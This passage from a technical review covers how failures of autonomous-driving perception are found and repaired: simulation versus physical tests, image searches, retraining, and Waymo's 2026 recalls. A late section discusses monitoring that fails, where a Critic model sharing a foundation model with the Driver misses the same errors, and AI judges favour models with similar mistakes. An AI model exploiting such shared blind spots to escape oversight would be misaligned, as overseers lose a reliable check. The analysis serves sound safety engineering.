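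A bigger problem is that the two tracks had different shapes. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, and the real one was a U with tighter bends. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to test whether the patterns would work on more than one layout. But a pattern that pulls the rover slightly to one side may be harmless on a long straight and send it off the track in a tight bend. Even a perfect simulation of the oval would have missed that failure. We can't tell how many of the 28 missed failures were due to the simulator and how many to the harder track.

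The two settings also had different oracles. In simulation, the rover failed if its centre strayed too far from the middle of the track. In reality, it failed only if both front wheels crossed the line and the line disappeared from the camera's view.

### Why 89% agreement can hide failures that do not recur

Carmakers also use cameras inside the car, for example to check whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) tests models that answer questions about a picture of the cabin. Its tool, ISU-Test, renders scenes from 3D models of people and objects and uses evolutionary search to find scenes that the system under test describes wrongly. A test fails if the system gets any feature wrong, such as which way a baby seat is facing. The table shows the share of tests that failed.

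| System under test | ISU-Test | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% |
| BMW prototype, standard version | 66.5% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% | 100% |

The search roughly doubled the failure rate for the BMW prototypes. Sorokin and Friedl also report an increase of up to ten times, but under a less strict rule that counts a test as failed only if it has more serious errors. Under that rule, 15.2% of the guided tests of Gemini failed, compared with 1.5% of the random ones.

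To check the rendered scenes, the team recreated 53 of them in a real car, using three volunteers, real objects and a doll for the baby. This took up to six hours. Three people who had not worked on the tool agreed that every recreation matched its original. The lighter BMW prototype then labelled each rendered image and each photograph three times, and the team kept the most common answer for each feature. They define agreement as

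(features right in both + features wrong in both) / all features compared,

and found 89%.

They call this a validity rate, but the 89% measures agreement across 12 features per scene and may not mean that 89% of the failures were real. Suppose the prototype gets exactly one feature wrong in every rendered image and none wrong in any photograph. The other 11 features still agree, so the agreement rate is 11/12, or 92%. That is higher than the reported figure, even though no failure recurred.

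The example is extreme, but the real numbers are also consistent with many failures not being reproduced. Twelve features in each of 53 scenes make 636 comparisons, so an 11% disagreement rate means about 70 disagreements. That averages more than one per scene, and one wrong feature is enough to turn a pass into a failure. The 53 scenes also came from both passing and failing tests, so some of them contained no failure to reproduce.

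Sorokin and Friedl plot the individual results but do not calculate how many of the features that were wrong in the rendered images were also wrong in the photographs, which an engineer would want to know. They report that features such as the driver's emotion and gender and the presence of a phone disagreed in only about 2% of cases. The prototype had more trouble with luggage behind the front seats and with a black seat belt on a black shirt. The seat belt matters more for safety than the luggage, but the agreement rate gives it no more weight than the driver's emotion.

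Some of the disagreement may not come from rendering, because the prototype doesn't always give the same answer to the same image. Its consistency over repeated runs was just over 90%, although taking the most common of three answers should remove much of the variation. Making the rendered images look more like photographs raised agreement by 2.6%.

### Which failures transfer

The table puts the four studies side by side.

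| Physical test | Simulated failures that recurred | Simulated passes that failed physically |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size car turning at a crossing | 5 of 8 (63%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Small car with corrupted images | About 90% | 25 of 86 (29%) |
| Rover with noisy patches in its images | 58 of 61 (95%) | 28 of 59 (47%) |
| Recreated car cabins | Not calculated | Not calculated |

When most physical tests fail, most simulated failures will recur, so the rover's 95%, the highest number in the first column, does not show that its simulator was the most accurate. The rover and the small car drove with badly disturbed images, and each failed in 72% of its physical tests. The full-size car had a normal view of an ordinary crossing and was unsafe in only six of 23 runs, so a match there is less likely to happen by chance.

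Physical tests don't always differ from simulation in the same direction. The rover and the small car with corrupted images both failed more often in reality than in simulation, while adversarial patterns did less harm. Tests with the full-size car showed both false alarms and one missed failure.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found where such differences come from by replacing one part of the simulation at a time. They also used a Donkey Car, this time with obstacles to avoid, and gave it two driving systems. One was a camera network trained on real images, and the other used lidar to locate obstacles and a separate planner to steer around them. They ran the same scenes in full simulation, on a real car with simulated sensor data, on a real car with virtual objects added to its real sensor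 data (mixed reality), and entirely in the real world. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| Test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

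The same camera network had five false alarms in one room and three missed failures in another. It was trained on real images of the first room, so the simulated version of that room probably differed too much from its training data. In the second room, the real background differed from the training images, but the simulation did not reproduce the visual change that caused the network's errors.

Using a real car with simulated sensor data made little difference to these results, while real sensor data made the verdicts match. This suggests the sensor data mattered more than the car's movements. The team confirmed this for the lidar system by giving the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, so it no longer relied on perception. All eight runs then succeeded in both simulation and reality. The simulator had missed the four failures because its lidar data was too clean.

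The experiment had very few runs, and its lidar system grouped points into obstacles with a fixed rule rather than a trained model. It is still better evidence about perception than a plain comparison of verdicts, because it changes one part and keeps the rest the same. Mixed reality is also practical for dangerous scenes. A team could test the braking car on an empty track and draw the pedestrian into its camera images, although a drawn pedestrian brings back some of the simulator's errors.

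Errors in simulating a vehicle's movement can matter too. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. The simulated car had between 3.5 and 11 times the real car's peak sideways acceleration, but about a tenth of its roll. Some of the extra acceleration is expected, because the simulated car reached 12.8 metres per second and the real one 5.6. But a car that accelerates harder sideways should also roll more, so at least one of the two simulated results must be wrong.

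The same study ran its physical tests where the risk was lowest, since a failed J-turn can roll the car over. Most teams have to do something similar, so physical evidence is likely to be scarcest for the most dangerous failures, which are the ones a failure search is meant to find.

Physical tests can also reveal problems unrelated to the simulated world. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, quotes an engineer's concern that a network may behave differently after developers compress and convert it to run on a vehicle's computer. A team that searches for failures in the original network may therefore be testing a slightly different network from the one the car will use.

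### Choosing which simulated passes to re-enact

Simulators miss failures, so teams should re-enact some of the simulated tests that passed as well as the failures their search found. There are usually far too many passes to re-enact them all.

Stocco and colleagues tried using the network's uncertainty to choose which simulated laps to repeat on the real track. They ran each image through the network many times, switching off randomly chosen parts each time, and measured how much the steering angle varied. A large variation suggests that the network is unsure. Of the 86 laps that were safe in simulation, 42 had above-median uncertainty, and 21 of those failed on the real track. Only four of the other 44 failed. Repeating just the 42 high-uncertainty laps would have found 21 of the 25 failures that simulation missed.

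The reported drawback is about 5% missed failures, or four out of 86 laps. Those four are 16% of the 25 failures the method was meant to find. The method also relies on the network's uncertainty being high when it is wrong, so it would not help with a detector that wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence.

### Correcting the simulator with a few physical runs

A small number of physical runs can also improve the simulator's predictions about scenes that nobody has re-enacted. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, developed a method for this that works in three steps:

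1. Run the system in simulation on a grid of 900 scenes, at several levels of random disturbance, and mark the region in which it fails.
2. Choose a first set of physical runs from the region that looks safe in simulation. Spread them out, and prefer scenes in which the machine goes through a wide range of positions or steering angles. Then train a Gaussian process on the simulated failures and the physical results. This is a statistical model that estimates the risk in an untested scene from the results of similar scenes.
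3. Pick the next physical run from the scenes that the model now considers safe, as far as possible from earlier runs. Retrain the model with the result, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The method uses all its physical runs to search for failures that the simulator missed. This makes sense if most of the simulator's failures are real, but the method would not detect any that were false alarms.

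The team tried it with 20 physical runs of a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target and 30 of a small racing car that follows a curved path. They then checked the predictions against 20 new physical runs on each machine.

| Machine and actual result | Predicted correctly from simulation alone | Predicted correctly after physical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, failed | 11% | 89% |
| Robot arm, succeeded | 91% | 82% |
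| Racing car, failed | 36% | 100% |
| Racing car, succeeded | 100% | 100% |

The improvement is large, although the test sets are small. For the robot arm, the percentages are consistent with 9 failures and 11 successes, so the method went from predicting one failure to eight, with one more false alarm. The simulator had left out the limits of the arm's reach and the slip of the car's tyres at speed. Both affect whole regions of the search space, so a few runs were enough to reveal them.

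Perception failures may be harder to correct in this way. Each search space had only two parameters, such as the block's starting coordinates, and the risk changed fairly smoothly between neighbouring scenes. If a detector fails at only one sun angle, tests at other angles would not reveal the failure. Parashar and colleagues also knew in advance which parameters to vary. If fog, sun, clothing and speed all changed at once, 30 runs would cover very few of the possible combinations.

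### Correcting the failure rate

Sometimes a team only needs to know how often the machine fails, and not in which scenes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, describes a method by Badithela and colleagues that uses a few scenes run in both settings to estimate the simulator's bias, then applies the correction to a large number of simulated tests. In its simplest form, the estimate is

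failure rate in all simulated tests + average of (physical result − simulated result) in the paired tests,

where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0.

Suppose the braking car fails in 12% of 10,000 simulated scenes. The team picks 50 of them at random and re-enacts them on a track. The car fails in both settings in five scenes, only in simulation in one, and only on the track in four. The failure rate in these 50 scenes is therefore (4 − 1)/50, or 6 percentage points, higher on the track than in simulation. Adding this difference to the original 12% gives a corrected failure rate of 18%.

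The track results alone would also give 18%, since the car failed in nine of the 50 scenes, but their standard error is about 5.4 percentage points, compared with about 4.4 for the corrected estimate. Without the simulator, the team would need about 76 track runs instead of 50 to reduce the standard error to 4.4 points.

The team gains more when simulated and physical results agree more closely scene by scene. If they were unrelated, the standard error would rise to about 7.1 points, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator. The survey also describes SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tasks whose designers check whether the controllers that do best in simulation also do best in reality. Agreement on overall rankings is not enough here, because a simulator could rank every controller correctly and still show each of them failing in the wrong scenes.

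The correction also requires the paired scenes to be drawn from the simulated ones at random, or at least with known probabilities. The rover study comes close, because it used equal numbers of simulated failures and passes from a known set, and anyone can reweight the two groups. The correction does not work for the seven hand-picked cases from the pedestrian crossing. Three were chosen because they lay close to a failure, and nobody knows how common such cases were among the other 1,287 tests.

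## Searching real photographs and retraining on what is found

A search can avoid a simulator's errors by looking for failures in existing photographs. Web collections hold billions of them, including photographs of conditions such as fog that a simulator would have to model. But a photograph doesn't react to what a car does, so these searches can find only failures of the perception component, not of the whole driving system. Most web photographs also lack reliable labels, so a person or a second model has to judge whether the system's output is correct.

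### Topics from a language model, verdicts from people

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) present AdaVision, a tool that a person and a language model use together. The search has four steps:

1. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign". The tool retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion web images with captions. It finds them with CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a phrase with similar meanings get similar lists.
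2. The model under test processes the pictures, and the user marks a few of the results as a pass, a failure or off-topic.
3. The tool blends the numbers for up to three on-topic pictures, preferably failures, with the numbers for the topic phrase. It then retrieves pictures close to the blend and puts the likely failures first.
4. When a topic runs dry, the language model GPT-3 suggests new ones. Its instructions include earlier topics with high failure rates and requests such as a list of conditions that make a stop sign hard to see.

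Forty people with some training in machine learning used the tool for 15 to 20 minutes and, in another session, a simpler version that retrieved pictures by topic phrase alone. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool, and 12 of them found at least two failure-prone topics with it, compared with one using the simpler version. Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly hidden by snow. ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, reported microwaves in pictures of kitchen worktops that had none.

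Gao and colleagues then checked whether the topics predicted failures in pictures the users had not seen. They took 30 topics covering six kinds of object, retrieved 50 new on-topic pictures for each and measured how often two classifiers failed. For comparison, they did the same with plain phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and with captions from Domino, a program that groups a model's errors automatically.

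| Source of the topic | ViT-H/14 failures | ResNet-50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain phrase | 1% | 16% |
| Domino, two versions | 7% and 9% | 20% and 25% |
| AdaVision | 28% | 57% |

The AdaVision search had targeted only ViT-H/14, so the ResNet-50 result shows that the two classifiers shared many of the weaknesses. Still, ViT-H/14 classified about seven in ten of the new pictures correctly. An AdaVision topic describes a condition in which failure is much more likely than usual, which is useful to an engineer but does not reliably predict individual failures. The new pictures also came from the same collection through the same retrieval method, so they are not an independent sample.

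### Objects that are not there

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) removed the person from the search. It tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, for false detections, which most perception error models leave out.

For each of 380 kinds of object, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might fool the model under test without containing the object. An image generator turns each description into a picture, and an optimiser adjusts the picture to

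minimise −log P(the model says the object is there) − log(1 − P(a separate detector finds it)).

The second term stops the optimiser from just drawing the object. If the model assigns a 90% probability to a dam and the detector assigns only 10%, the total is about 0.2. If the optimiser draws an actual dam and the detector's probability rises to 90%, the total rises to about 2.4.

The program uses the generated pictures only as search queries. It retrieves the 20 real images most similar to each one and keeps those in which the model reports the object but the detector doesn't. To check whether the error recurs in similar pictures, it then retrieves 50 neighbours of each kept image and groups the ones the model also gets wrong. Across three models, it collected about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 groups. Some groups make sense, such as pictures of water cannons in which a model reported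 a fireboat, but others would be hard to guess. One model reported a leopard in photographs of beads, and another reported a dam in pictures of bare feet, orange leaves and cartoon frogs.

The detector decides whether an object is present, so when it misses one, the model's correct answer is counted as a failure. Augustin and colleagues inspected 3,800 of the images found for a model called PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% and the answer was debatable in another 7.8%, so about 87% were clear errors by the model. The 5.2% is lower than the equivalent figure for POPE, an established benchmark for such errors, where 25.5% of PaliGemma's 137 supposed false detections were correct.

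The 5.2% matters more when a team reuses the images to test a better model. Llama 3.2-VL reported the object in only about 10% of the images that the optimised queries had found for PaliGemma. If about 5% of those images really contain the object, up to half of Llama's apparent errors could be correct answers.

For a cleaner test, Augustin and colleagues took images that had fooled both Llama 3.2-VL and Qwen2-VL, and had two people confirm that the object was absent. The remaining 1,341 images, covering 70 kinds of object, form the negative half of a benchmark called DASH-B. Four models not used to build it correctly answered "no" on between 41% and 77% of these images. Three of those models had scored 95% to 97% on the equivalent part of POPE. The weaknesses therefore carry over to other models, but the low scores don't measure how often these models report absent objects in ordinary pictures,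 because every image had already fooled two models.

Neither search gives a failure rate for a car, because people choose what to photograph and post online. Those images include subjects, such as cartoon frogs, that a car's braking camera will rarely record.

### Do groups of errors help people predict failures?

A team with a large labelled test set can skip retrieval and look for patterns in the errors it already has. Slice discovery algorithms turn each image into a list of numbers and group similar images that the model often misclassifies. An engineer describes what the images in a group have in common, for example "stop signs in snow". The company might then send cars to collect more data in snowy places, which would be a waste if snow was not causing the errors.

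Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such descriptions are right. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs from Domino, from a similar program called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the model did badly. Johnson and colleagues then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description and calculated

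gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on images that match the description.

A description counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. The test covered the 136 descriptions that had enough matching photographs. The share of correct descriptions was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino, and only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant.

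Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted nearly every image in a group. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the programs pick out errors. Suppose a detector misses 10% of trains in any weather, and the test set has 200 photographs of trains in snow. A program could return the 20 misses among them as a group, and every image would show snow even though snow made no difference to how often the detector missed trains.

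People also interpret the same group differently. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, all three disagreed.

Domino did much better in this study than in the comparison with AdaVision. A likely reason is that people described the groups here, while software wrote the captions in the AdaVision comparison. Many of those captions were useless, such as "a photo of setup by banana", and Gao and colleagues had to leave them out of the failure rates. ViT-H/14 also made few errors on the test set, so Domino had little to group. Whether a description comes from people or software, a team can check it before paying for more data by running the model on new photographs that fit it.

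### Artificial disturbances and natural change

Many searches use software to add fog, blur or noise to real photographs. This is easier than finding photographs of every condition, but a model that withstands artificial disturbances may not withstand natural ones.

The classic comparison is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020). It tests 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. The artificial conditions include adversarial examples and 38 kinds of image corruption. The natural ones use unaltered images, such as those in a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, photographs of household objects in unusual settings, and neighbouring video frames.

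A model that is better at everything will also do better on difficult images, so Taori and colleagues separate robustness from general accuracy. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the standard test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the changed one. From models with no special robustness training, they estimate β(x), the accuracy on the changed set that one would expect from a model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of f is then

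ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard set score 68% on the changed one. A model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% has no effective robustness if ordinary models at 90% also score 76%, even though it does better on the changed set than the model that scores 71%.

By this measure, resistance to artificial disturbances at most weakly predicted resistance to natural change. Most techniques meant to make models robust gave no effective robustness on the natural tests. Training on much more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small. Three of the best models trained this way gained between 1.1 and 2.1 points on the dataset changes, and one trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

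The same study also has some evidence on the other side. Models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video test and 4.9 on another. These tests score a model on its worst frame among near-identical ones, and a camera used for braking needs that kind of consistency. But the training also lowered the models' general accuracy. Among models of one common design, those with the training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frame in the first test, and 0.7 points less accurate in the second, than those without it.

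Most of the 204 models were trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs. Current models are trained on far larger and more varied collections, and training on such data was the only change that helped consistently. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how well artificial tests predict the behaviour of a 2026 model.

Unfamiliar objects still cause trouble for recent driving systems. KE:SAI's *Talks*, a research group's page of lecture summaries, includes a September 2026 talk by Andreas Geiger on the Fail2Drive benchmark. The benchmark pairs familiar routes in the CARLA simulator with versions that contain new objects or situations. Leading driving systems did much worse on the new versions, and some ignored kinds of obstacles they had not seen in training. Because both versions are simulated, these results concern novelty rather than the difference between artificial and natural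 images.

### What a successful repair has to show

Teams look for failures mainly to fix them, usually by training the model further on those failures. Whether the fix appears to have worked depends on the images used to test the model.

Suppose the braking team finds 200 simulated scenes in which low sun hides the pedestrian, and retrains the detector on them. If the detector then passes all 200, it may have memorised them. If it also passes 200 new low-sun scenes from the same simulator, it has learned something that applies across the simulator's scenes, but that could be a quirk of the simulator, such as an unnaturally sharp outline around every pedestrian. Photographs of pedestrians in real low sun contain neither the memorised scenes nor the quirk, so only success on those photographs shows that the repair generalises to the real world.

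Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, ran an early experiment of this kind on a car detector. Their program pastes up to three cars onto a road background and varies 14 settings, including the cars' positions, the brightness and the contrast. Images that the detector gets wrong go into the training set, and their settings go into an "error table". The team can look for patterns in this table, such as missed white cars on forest roads, and use them to generate more failures. The detector was squeezeDet, according to *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit that includes the method.

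Dreossi and colleagues report that training on these failures worked better than the usual practice of adding cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of existing images. All their images came from the same generator, so the comparison between training methods is fair. However, they measured the improvement only on new images from that generator and have no evidence about real roads. In *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Seshia (2021) mentions that a Boeing research project later used the toolkit to find failures in an automated aircraft taxiing system and retrain it, but gives no failure rates.

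The AdaVision study tested its repairs more thoroughly. Gao and colleagues trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 pictures, 20 from each of the 30 topics. As a control, they trained another copy on 600 ordinary pictures of the same six kinds of object. The table shows each version's accuracy.

| Test images | Before | Trained on ordinary pictures | Trained on AdaVision pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures on the 30 topics, same collection | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
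| New pictures on the 30 topics, Google search | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Five other datasets, the six kinds of object | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet, everything | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The first row measures new cases from the same search. The next two use real images from elsewhere, and the improvement there is good evidence that the repair generalised. Gao and colleagues also checked for side effects. For example, a model retrained to stop detecting microwaves on every worktop might start to miss real ones. Accuracy on 19 such contrasting topics did not fall.

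The control shows how much of the gain came from the search. In the first row, ordinary pictures account for 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained, which leaves 8.7 for the targeted pictures. On the other five datasets, ordinary pictures account for 4.1 of the 6 points, which leaves 1.9. The targeted pictures clearly helped with the conditions that the search had identified, including in photographs from Google, but they added little beyond those conditions.

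Retraining on images found by DASH had similar results. Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on images in which it had reported an object that wasn't there, mixed with twice as many that did contain the object. Its accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. None of the DASH-B images were in the training data, but they came from the same kind of search. On three benchmarks that other teams had built from real photographs, accuracy rose by 2.2 and 0.3 points on two and fell by 0.8 points on the third. The model also became slightly worse at writing captions and answering general questions. Augustin and colleagues call this a small proof of concept and suggest including the found images in broader training.

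### Practising dangerous scenes

Researchers have recently retrained whole driving models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. The training scenes come from recordings of real drives. Gaussian splatting rebuilds a recorded street in three dimensions, so software can add or move road users and show the result from new viewpoints.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, added a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it to driving scenes. They measured how often each model's planned path hit the pedestrian at different levels of difficulty, then generated more training scenes at the levels with the most failures. The models learned to imitate a rule-based driver in those scenes. After five rounds, the share of collision-free plans from one model, ReCogDrive, rose from 39% to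 77% on held-out test scenes from the same generator.

Most of that gain came from training on this type of scene, rather than from targeting failures. With the same amount of training, spreading the new scenes evenly across the levels gave 69%, while concentrating them on failures gave 75%.

A collision score alone would also have made a useless repair look successful. Luo and colleagues paired each dangerous scene with an otherwise identical one without a pedestrian. When they left the pedestrian-free scenes out of the training data, the collision-free share rose to 94%, but only because the model braked everywhere. Its progress in the harmless scenes fell by about two thirds. Even the model trained on both kinds of scene improved mainly by slowing down before it reached the parked vehicle. It improved much less at braking after the pedestrian appeared, so the result is only weak evidence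 of better perception.

The team then put ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a test track with a pedestrian dummy, without further training on real data. The table also includes a version with additional closed-loop training.

| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe passages in closed-loop simulation | Safe passages on the track | Collision-free plans on recorded track images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 1 of 5 | 78% |
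| Trained to imitate | 43% | 4 of 5 | 99% |
| With closed-loop training as well | 86% | 2 of 5 | 65% |

The version that did best in simulation was not the best on the track, so a team that tested its repair only in the simulator would have chosen the wrong version. Five runs of each version are too few to establish this reversal on their own. Even the improvement from one safe passage to four would occur by chance about 10% of the time if the training had made no difference. However, the results on the recorded images also support the reversal. Luo and colleagues suggest that the closed-loop training may have concentrated on the first point of the planned path at the expense of the rest.

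*World Engine* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation. It runs a driving model on recorded scenes, picks out those that end in a collision or off the road, and generates variations in which other traffic behaves differently. It then trains the model on these variations, rewarding safety, comfort and progress. On 288 difficult scenes from drives outside the training data, the share that the model completed safely rose from 74% to 89%. Extra training on recordings of ordinary driving lowered the share to 70%, so the choice of scenes mattered. These figures come from the simulator that the model had trained in. According to the paper, the simulated images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, and the method can't discover a type of danger that no recording contains.

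The same study applied the method to a Huawei driving system trained on 80,000 hours of driving. In Huawei's own simulation tests, collisions after another car cut in fell by 45.5%, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare scenes fell by 15.8%. The KE:SAI summary of another of Geiger's talks says the method "reduces collisions by 45%", but that figure applies only to collisions after a cut-in.

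The only independent real-world test was about 200 kilometres of driving in Shanghai. The retrained system needed no safety interventions and the original needed one. *World Engine* presents this as a sign that the improvement carries over to the road, but the evidence is very weak. If the retrained system still needed an intervention every 200 kilometres on average, it would have a 37% chance of completing the test without one. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than one per 200 kilometres, it would have to drive about 600 kilometres without an intervention, by the same calculation that gave 275 million miles for fatal crashes.

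## Failures in deployed robotaxis, and the risk of shared blind spots

A 200-kilometre test drive is too short to reveal much about rare failures, but Waymo's driverless robotaxis cover millions of miles a week. When the company identifies a safety defect, US law requires it to file a report with NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. These reports are some of the best public evidence of failures that reached the road despite a large automated search.

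### The Driver, the Simulator and the Critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems built on one large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates virtual worlds for training and testing the Driver, and the Critic looks for poor driving in simulated runs and in recordings from the road.

One part of that network combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and a richer numerical summary of the scene. Another part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path. Waymo adapts the network to each of the three jobs, then trains smaller models to imitate the adapted versions, because the full-size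 ones are too big to run in a car or to process hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

The three systems form two loops. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving in road recordings, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them. The new version then drives in the Simulator, where the Critic checks the fix. The Critic therefore acts as an oracle at both stages, helping to decide what counts as a failure and whether a repair has worked.

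Waymo has since added a learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, which it built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Engineers can describe a scene in words and get matching camera and lidar data. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, Waymo expects the simulator to produce situations that its fleet has never recorded. Published examples include a tornado, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac. This widens the search space considerably, but other learned simulators have sometimes shown a system succeeding where it failed in reality.

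### When the tester misses what the driver misses

A tester built from the same foundation model as the driver may have the same weaknesses. If that model has learned too little about how cones close a lane, the Driver may steer between them and the Critic may not flag the error.

The share of scenes in which an error goes unnoticed is

P(driver misreads the scene) × P(tester misses the error, given that the driver misread the scene).

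Suppose the driver misreads 1,000 of 100,000 scenes. A tester that misses 10% of those errors reports 900 and leaves 100 undetected, while one that misses 60% reports 400 and leaves 600 undetected. If a team switched from the first tester to the second and looked only at the reports, it would think the driver had improved, even though six times as many errors were going undetected.

Planted faults are a poor way to measure the tester's miss rate here, because the faults engineers think of may be obvious to the foundation model. The team needs a set of the driver's own errors found without the tester, for example by having people review a random sample of drives.

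Independent development does not guarantee independent errors either. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs to the same specification, then ran each program on a million test inputs. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about a tenth as many inputs with shared failures.

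The programs shared no code, so the most likely explanation is that some inputs were hard for all the programmers. A half-hidden pedestrian in fog could be hard in the same way for any camera-based model. Knight and Leveson used student programmers and one small problem, so their factor of ten does not carry over to driving. Their experiment is still good evidence against simply multiplying two error rates.

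Two studies of language models found similar overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

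Waymo's Critic examines driving rather than written answers. Waymo's posts do not include the share of the Driver's errors that the Critic misses, so the 60% in the example above is an assumption. However, the Driver and the Critic share a foundation model, which gives them more in common than most of the models in these studies had. A team should therefore measure how much their errors overlap before treating the Critic as an independent check.

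### Hindsight and separate checks

The Critic has a large advantage over the Driver because it can use recordings of what happened next. A car approaching roadworks has to interpret distant cones in a fraction of a second. The recording also covers the following ten seconds, when the cones pass close to the car and workers or machinery may come into view. Even a Critic with exactly the same knowledge as the Driver could use this later evidence to detect that the Driver had misinterpreted the cones.

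Hindsight helps less when an error has no visible consequence. If a car drives down an empty closed lane and rejoins traffic, the Critic has to recognise that the lane was closed. Suppose half of the driver's errors leave clear evidence in the recording, and the tester misses 20% of those and 60% of the rest. It then misses 40% of errors overall, which leaves undetected errors in 0.4% of scenes. That is lower than the 0.6% for a tester that misses 60% of all errors, but four times the rate for one that misses 10%.

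Waymo also has checks outside the Critic. Its engineers use feedback from riders and communities. A rider who complains about being driven through roadworks, for example, does not share the foundation model's weaknesses. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve readiness criteria that the company applies before a major software release. An internal safety board has a role in these release decisions, and Waymo compares its predictions with results after release.

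Inside the car, a separate validation layer checks every path the Driver proposes and can reject one that breaks a traffic law or risks a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, says such safeguards are needed because even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo calls the layer independent, but according to its earlier post, the foundation model's decoder supplies signals for validating the path. If the layer relies on that model to find the cones and the model misses them, the layer could approve a path through them. A layer that detected obstacles on its own would be a much stronger check, but Waymo does not specify how much of its perception the layer shares with the model.

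Field monitoring catches some failures, but only after they have happened on the road. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that had let cars stop for school buses and then pass them while the buses' red lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the affected software dated from a release that August, and Waymo's fleet monitoring identified the first known case.

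### The 2026 recalls

In a robotaxi software recall, the company reports a defect, then changes the software or restricts where the cars can go. This usually doesn't require taking the cars to a garage. The table shows four recalls that Waymo filed in 2026.

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Response at the time of filing or soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water on faster roads but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive |
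| June | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update |
| November | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| November | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic | Software update |

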